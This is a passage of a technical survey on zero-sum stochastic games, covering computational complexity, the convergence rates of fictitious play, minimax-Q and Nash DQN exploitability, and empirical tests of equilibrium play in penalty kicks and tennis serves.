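A polynomial-time method for discounted games isn't enough to compute the long-run average in polynomial time when players move simultaneously, because the discount factor may have too many digits. To bring the discounted value of hide-or-run within 0.001 of its limit, 1 − γ has to be about 0.000001, the square of the error. Larger games can repeat this squaring many times, and ten squarings turn 0.001 into 10⁻³⁰⁷². In the worst case, the number of digits grows exponentially with the size of the game, whereas in turn-based games a polynomial number is enough.

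Near-optimal strategies have the same problem. Asadi and Chatterjee note that even in games about reaching a target, these strategies can require probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponential space. In 2004 Chatterjee and two coauthors claimed that one could guess such strategies and check them efficiently, but Etessami and Yannakakis found an error in the proof four years later. For long-run averages in general, a near-optimal strategy may also need unbounded memory, as in the Big Match, so one can't describe it by writing down a probability for each state.

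Very small numbers can be written more compactly by recording their exponents. In binary, 2 to the power −2⁵⁰ has about 10¹⁵ digits when written out, but 2⁵⁰ has only 51. Frederiksen and Miltersen used this kind of notation for strategies in 2013. Checking those strategies still required an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers questions from the class NP.

Asadi and Chatterjee removed the oracle by proving that approximating long-run average values is in TFNP, a class of search problems in which a solution always exists and a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Factoring whole numbers is one example, since every number has a factorization that is easy to check. The result does not settle whether a computer can find a solution quickly. In the proof, they replace the long-run average game with a discounted game whose γ is extremely close to 1, which also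 avoids the need for strategies with memory.

Deciding whether the value is at least a given number can be harder than approximating the value. In hide-or-run with γ = 1/2, the value is 2 − √2, or about 0.585786. An approximation to within 0.001 isn't precise enough to determine whether the value is at least 0.5858, but one to within 0.000001 shows that it isn't. In larger games, the value may be so close to the threshold that no approximation of reasonable length is precise enough.

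Asadi and Chatterjee proved that this exact question is PosSLP-hard, even for games about reaching a target. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold question would also solve PosSLP in polynomial time. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a short program that starts with the number 1 and adds, subtracts and multiplies ends with a positive result. It is difficult because the numbers can be so large. A program that adds 1 to itself and then squares the result a hundred times produces a number with more than 10³⁰ binary digits, and another step may subtract a number almost as large.

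## Whether learning programs and people reach equilibrium play

The algorithms in the previous section need a complete description of the game. Players who can't calculate an equilibrium may still approach one by responding to their opponents' past moves.

### Best responses to the past

George Brown proposed a simple learning rule called fictitious play around 1950. In every round, the two players act simultaneously. Each counts how often the other has used each action, treats those proportions as the other's mixed strategy, and plays a best response to it.

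In M, Player 1 prefers Row 1 if Player 2 has played Column 1 more than 2/5 of the time. Player 2 prefers Column 1 if he has played Row 1 less than 2/5 of the time. If they start with Row 1 and Column 1, the first fifteen rounds are:

| Rounds | Actions | Share of Row 1 so far | Share of Column 1 so far | Equilibrium gap of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row 1, Column 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2–3 | Row 1, Column 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
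| 4–8 | Row 2, Column 2 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| 9–12 | Row 2, Column 1 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| 13–15 | Row 1, Column 1 | 2/5 | 8/15 | 2/5 |

The players go through the same cycle of switching that rules out a pure equilibrium in M. But as the counts grow, each new round changes the shares less, so the players take longer to switch. The next time they reach Row 1 and Column 2, they stay there for at least five rounds instead of two. The shares keep moving above and below 2/5, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

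Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if both players use fictitious play in any matrix game, their average strategies approach the set of equilibria, whatever their first moves and however they break ties.

### How fast the averages converge

Robinson's proof implies only a very weak upper bound on how long this takes. For a game with m rows and n columns, the gap after t rounds is at most a constant divided by the (m + n − 2)th root of t. Halving this bound on the gap takes four times as many rounds for M, where the root is a square root, and 262,144 times as many for a ten-by-ten game, where it is the 18th root.

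Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds in games of every size. Rock-paper-scissors fits this conjecture. If both players start with the same action and break ties in the same way, they play it once, the next action three times, the next five times, and so on. After 900 rounds they have used the three actions 280, 300 and 320 times, and the gap is 0.044. After 3,600 rounds it is 0.022.

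Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found the first counterexamples to Karlin's conjecture in 2014. In their games, each player has n actions, and Player 1 wins one unit if the two choices match and nothing otherwise. The gap can shrink as slowly as one over the nth root of t, but only if an adversary keeps breaking ties in the way that slows convergence most. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono showed in 2021 that play in the same games converges at Karlin's rate if the players break ties in a fixed order. The conjecture could therefore still have held for every game in which ties play no part.

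Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, ruled this out with a ten-by-ten game that has no ties after the first round. Nine of the actions form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors, and both players use the tenth only once, at the start. Play stays in one copy for a while, moves to the next, and eventually returns to the first. The payoffs that link the copies cancel earlier progress, so each visit begins almost as if the players had just started learning.

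The kth visit takes a number of rounds proportional to k² and raises the highest cumulative payoff of any action by an amount proportional to k. After k visits, the total number of rounds, t, is roughly proportional to k³, and the highest cumulative payoff is roughly proportional to k². The gap in this game is twice that payoff divided by t, so it is proportional to k²/k³ = 1/k, or one over the cube root of t. Halving the gap therefore takes eight times as many rounds.

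The gap can shrink even more slowly than one over the cube root of t. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) constructed, for every whole number k from 2 upward, a game in which the gap shrinks like one over the kth root of t, again without ties after the first round. Each game contains the previous one intact and adds actions that repeatedly restore the earlier relative payoffs of the smaller game's actions, so the players must repeat long stretches of play in it. The game for k = 4 has 20 actions per player and the game for k = 8 has 76. In the latter, halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds.

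Abernethy and colleagues developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in Lean. The result implies that no fixed power of t describes the worst case for all matrix games. They leave open which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate, and whether convergence in n-by-n games without ties can be as slow as Robinson's limit allows.

Fictitious play gives every past round equal weight, so after t rounds a new action moves the average only 1/(t + 1) of the way toward that action. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) instead choose the size of each step to minimize the gap. Without a safeguard, this method can get stuck. Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors start with rock. The best step toward paper takes them to 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper, against which paper and scissors do equally well. If the players break the tie in favor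 of paper, any further step widens the gap, so the method stops there. To prevent this, they require every step to have a small minimum size, and they prove that the gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, with a constant that depends on the game. The method is more a way to compute an equilibrium than a description of how opponents learn, because both players must use the same step size, chosen with knowledge of both strategies.

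### What the average leaves out

The average strategies can be close to equilibrium while the players' current actions are not. After 900 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the gap of the average strategies is only 0.044, but both players then choose the same action 61 times in a row. In M, the players use a pure strategy in every round, and every pair of pure strategies has a gap of at least 2.

An opponent who knows the rule can exploit a player who follows it. Suppose Player 1 uses fictitious play in M and Player 2 doesn't. She can work out his next row from her own past choices and win one unit nearly every round. In the long run, she then chooses Column 1 in 2/5 of the rounds, but he chooses Row 1 in about 3/5. Robinson's theorem doesn't apply because only one player is using the rule.

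Regret matching, which Becker and Sunberg use inside their search program, protects a player from such an opponent. A player's regret for an action is how much more he would have earned so far by always using it. In each round, he chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. For M, the theory limits his average regret after T rounds to 3√2/√T, which is about 0.042 after 10,000 rounds. The better of the two fixed rows always averages at least 1/5, so his expected average payoff over those 10,000 rounds is at least 0.157 whatever Player 2 does, if she can't see his random draws. If both players use the rule, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

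In games with many equilibria, such as M with an added column of 1/10s, even the averages may never settle. Moon proves for such games that a player who starts fictitious play without prior beliefs never converges to a single optimal strategy, however he breaks ties. His average strategy approaches the range of optimal strategies but keeps moving. The gap still shrinks to zero, so this matters only for predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

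### Minimax-Q and a soccer game

In a game with states, players also have to learn what each state is worth. Michael Littman's minimax-Q, from 1994, does this without knowing the rewards or transition probabilities in advance. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a, b) for every state and pair of actions. After the players choose a and b in state s, receive the reward r and move to s′, it replaces the estimate with

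(1 − α)Q(s, a, b) + α[r + γ × value of the matrix game Q(s′, ·, ·)]

where α, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight the new observation gets. This is the Shapley operator applied to one observed transition at a time. If the players keep trying every pair of actions in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the true values.

Suppose a program learning the hide-or-run game with γ = 3/4 starts with every estimate at 0 and uses α = 1/2. If Player 1 hides while Player 2 throws, and in the next game runs while she waits, he wins one unit each time, and the estimates for those two pairs of actions rise to 1/2. The matrix of estimates now has rows (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0), and its value is 1/4. If he next hides while she waits, there is no reward, but they play again, so the estimate for that pair becomes (1/2)(3/4)(1/4) = 3/32, which is still far below its true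 value of 1/2.

Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of only the player's own actions and treats the opponent as part of the environment. It learns one preferred action for each state. In hide-or-run, such a strategy guarantees Player 1 nothing, because Player 2 can wait forever if Player 1 always hides and throw at once if he always runs.

Littman compared minimax-Q with ordinary Q-learning in a small soccer game. Two players move simultaneously on a four-by-five grid, and each tries to carry the ball into the other's goal. He trained two players with each method, using either a random opponent or another learner. All four beat a random player in more than 99% of games. He then fixed each player's strategy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q players won a little over a third of their games against their challengers, and the Q-learning players won none.

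Soccer on this grid is a fair game, so an equilibrium strategy would have won about half the time even against its challenger. The minimax-Q players were still some way from equilibrium. Games against a random opponent revealed neither this nor the much larger weakness of the Q-learning players.

### Trained opponents today

Later programs replace the table of estimates with a neural network, which can handle far more states. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) combined such a network with an update much like Littman's to make Nash DQN. They tested it on six two-player video games with simultaneous moves. They fixed each trained player's strategy and trained a separate program, an exploiter, to beat it. The games are symmetric, so an exploiter that scores above zero has found a weakness.

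In *Boxing*, one method trained each player to respond to its opponent's latest strategy. This sometimes produced a boxer that hid in a corner, where an average opponent might not find it. The exploiter learned to find it and beat even the best boxer trained this way by about 69 points. The exploiter lost to the best Nash DQN boxer by about 75 points. Nash DQN's exploiter also scored below zero in *Pong*, *Tennis* and *Double Dunk*. In *Surround*, the exploiter beat every method's players.

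If an exploiter has a positive score against a strategy, the strategy has a weakness that loses it at least that many points. A negative score doesn't show that the strategy has no weakness. In a symmetric game, the exploiter could break even on average by copying the strategy, so an exploiter that loses by 75 points is at least 75 points short of the best response.

Ding and colleagues measured how far their exploiter fell short of a perfect best response in two small games whose exact equilibria they had calculated. Against an equilibrium strategy in the smaller game, a perfect best response would have earned 0.29, and the exploiter earned 0.26. In the larger game, the figures were 0.13 and 0.04. In the video games, they also trained some exploiters five times as long. Most of the Nash DQN players still resisted exploitation, but the *Double Dunk* player did not, so its earlier success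 had come partly from too little exploiter training.

Researchers can also have programs play each other, as Becker and Sunberg did with versions of Simultaneous AlphaZero. In one game, an attacker steers toward a goal while a defender tries to intercept. Search with learned values beat search without them by an average of 0.60, with each version playing both roles equally often. But a strategy can beat another and still be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock beats always playing scissors but loses to paper. The result therefore doesn't show how either version would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

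On a small instance of the attacker's game, Becker and Sunberg calculated the equilibrium gap directly. Reusing information from a related game reduced the average gap from 0.251 to 0.150 over 32 trials. A calculated gap covers every deviation, including those that a trained exploiter might miss. In games too large for this calculation, a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on the gap. An upper bound requires a proof, such as the lists of guarantees checkable state by state.

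### What equilibrium predicts about people

Researchers can test two equilibrium predictions about people's play without knowing the payoffs. In a game that each player either wins or loses, every action a player uses should win equally often. When the players meet repeatedly in the same situation, their choices should be serially independent, so that past choices don't help predict the next one.

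The prediction about winning tests the opponent's play, because the opponent's mixture makes a player's actions equally good, while the prediction about independence tests the player's own play.

In 1987 Barry O'Neill published an experiment with a game designed to test whether people play equilibrium strategies. Each player holds a joker and three number cards, and both show a card at the same time. Player 1 wins if both show jokers or if they show different numbers. In equilibrium, each player shows the joker with probability 2/5 and each number with probability 1/5, and Player 1 wins 2/5 of the time. Each player can only win or lose, so their attitudes to risk don't affect the equilibrium.

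O'Neill had 25 fixed pairs play 105 rounds each, making 5,250 choices in all. He saw the results as support for the theory because the overall proportions were close to equilibrium. But overall proportions can look perfect even when half the players use the joker too often and the other half too rarely. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, tested the players individually and firmly rejected the hypothesis that jokers and number cards won equally often.

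Experts might come closer to equilibrium. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional soccer players came close to it in laboratory games. Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley tried to confirm this in 2010 with American professional soccer players, leading poker players, professional bridge players and college students. None of the four groups came close. Wooders argued in the same year that even the 2008 data were inconsistent with equilibrium. Experience with one game may therefore not help much in another, but these experiments don't show how experts play their own games.

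### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

Palacios-Huerta (2003) used 1,417 penalty kicks to test for equilibrium play, focusing on 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each been involved in at least 30. He could reject equal scoring rates for left and right at the 5% level for only two of the kickers, and chance alone would produce about one such rejection. However, as Gauriot and colleagues point out, a kicker faces different goalkeepers, so his kicks don't all belong to the same game.

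A tennis match provides many more repetitions between the same two players. In 2001, Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, treated each serve as a two-by-two game. The server aims to the receiver's left or right while the receiver leans one way or the other. In an example from Gauriot and colleagues, the server wins the point with these probabilities:

| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
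|---|---|---|
| Serve left | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Serve right | 0.73 | 0.49 |

In equilibrium, the server serves left with probability 8/15. The receiver leans left with probability 2/3, so the server wins 65% of the points whichever way he serves. Researchers can't fill in such a table from real matches because nobody can observe which way a receiver was leaning. They can only compare how often the server wins when he serves left and when he serves right.

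Walker and Wooders used videotapes of ten important matches, with about 3,000 first serves. Each match contains four such games, because either player may serve and the points alternate between the two sides of the court. In 40 games, about two should fail a test at the 5% level by chance, and only one did. In that game, Pete Sampras won 61% of points when he served left and 85% when he served right.

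But many of the differences would have been hard to detect. In one game of the 1974 Wimbledon match, Ken Rosewall served left 70 times and won 71% of those points, and served right five times and won three. Five serves are very little evidence of his true chances on that side.

### Why a point can stand for the match

Tennis players want to win the match, and points are only a means to that end. Suppose that the server will win the match with probability W if he wins the current point and L if he loses it. If he wins the point with probability π, his chance of winning the match is

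L + (W − L)π

As long as W is greater than L, this only shifts and rescales the payoffs, so the equilibrium strategies are the same for the point and the match. With W = 0.7 and L = 0.5, the server in the example has a 63% chance of winning the match, but he still serves left with probability 8/15. W − L is larger on more important points, but he should mix his serves in the same proportions.

Walker, Wooders and Amir (2010) proved in *Equilibrium play in matches* that, for a class of contests, playing the equilibrium of each point is an equilibrium of the match if winning a point is always better than losing it. If each point has only one equilibrium, so does the match. The players should therefore ignore the score, except when it changes their chances of winning the point.

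The argument relies on each point having only two outcomes. In a chess match, a game can also end in a draw, and the players then need to know how much a draw is worth. Lasso de la Vega and Volij (2016), in *The value of a draw in quasi-binary matches*, show that the result still holds if a draw means replaying the same game. A draw is then worth what the game was worth before it began. In their example, a simplified chess game is worth 2/3 of a point to White, so a draw is too. They also note that the earlier theorem treats a match that never ends as the worst outcome for both players, so the contest is not, strictly speaking, zero-sum. Their version counts an endless match as 0 for both.

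The argument also assumes that the direction of a serve affects only the current point. If a player serves better when he repeats the direction of his last serve, his choice also changes the payoffs on the next point, as in a stochastic game. Tiredness can have the same effect.

### Half a million serves

Gauriot and colleagues had much more data, with 465,262 usable serves from 3,172 professional matches that a ball-tracking system recorded between 2005 and 2009. They tested each server against each opponent separately and checked whether the results varied more than chance would explain. Adding up the results for all players could have been misleading, because strong servers may serve left more often than weak ones. The totals would then favor left even if every player won equally often on both sides.

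They first used simulations to find out what such tests can detect. Suppose every receiver in the example leans left 60% of the time instead of two-thirds. Serving left then wins 66.4% of points and serving right wins 63.4%. With 40 games, as in the 2001 study, the two joint tests that Walker and Wooders used would detect this error only 5.5% and 8.5% of the time, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5% when there is no error. A better test raises the chance of detection to 13.1%, which is still poor. The 2001 result therefore ruled out large errors by the receivers, but not moderate ones.

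With 7,000 games, the new test is far more sensitive. If receivers lean left 65% of the time, the server's two success rates differ by less than one percentage point, and the test detects the difference 85% of the time. With that many games, the old tests usually reject equal success rates even when the rates are equal. The new test includes a random draw to keep the rate of false alarms at exactly 5%, so Gauriot and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on the same data.

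For men's first serves, Gauriot and colleagues rejected equal success rates in only one of the 10,000 runs. This is strong evidence that male professionals lean left and right in nearly equilibrium proportions, at least if they tend to err in the same direction, as the simulated receivers did. For women's first serves, they rejected equality in 45% of the runs. The results were consistent with equilibrium when the receiver ranked in the top half of the women in the sample, but clearly weren't for lower-ranked receivers. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men's faster serves make errors more damaging, so men who make them rarely reach the top tournaments.

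The prediction of independence failed for both men and women, as it had in the smaller study, because players switch direction too often. Gauriot and colleagues estimate that, after serving right, a player who uses both directions equally serves right again 42% of the time among men and 34% among women. Higher-ranked men switch less excessively, but rank makes no clear difference among women.

A receiver can exploit this pattern but gains little from it. Suppose the server in the example becomes eight percentage points more likely to serve left after a serve to the right. A receiver who notices can lean left on every point that follows a serve to the right, and the server will then win about 64% of those points instead of 65%. Such a small loss may be hard to notice during a match, which could explain why even professionals keep making the mistake.

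### Evidence that the best servers could do better

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) reached a very different conclusion about success rates. They studied the serves of elite players such as Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, and added a third direction, straight at the receiver's body. They also analyzed whole service games, in which one player serves until somebody has won at least four points and leads by two. Their analysis allowed a server's success to depend on the score and on where he had served before.

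For most of the elite players, they rejected the hypothesis that every serve direction gives the same chance of winning the service game. Their test is more sensitive partly because tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. Raising a server's share of points won from 50% to 55% raises his share of service games won from 50% to 62%. Their model also changes how to interpret the evidence on switching, because equilibrium play need not be serially independent if one serve affects the success of the next.

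Anderson and colleagues then calculated each server's best response to his opponent's estimated behavior. Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic would rise from 71% to 91.5%. If he were equally likely to win every point, this would mean winning about 71% of points on serve instead of 59%, a very large improvement against an opponent he has faced so often. Searching for the best serve in every situation tends to pick serves whose success the data overstate by chance. To allow for this, they repeated the calculation with many plausible sets of probabilities, and the gains remained significant.

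These are the gains from a unilateral deviation, because the calculation holds the receiver's behavior fixed. A real receiver would eventually notice that the server had stopped mixing and would adapt, so Anderson and colleagues don't advise players to use the calculated strategies. They also found less predictable strategies that would still improve the servers' results. Their best explanation for the errors is that servers choose sensibly given what they believe, but misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths and weaknesses.
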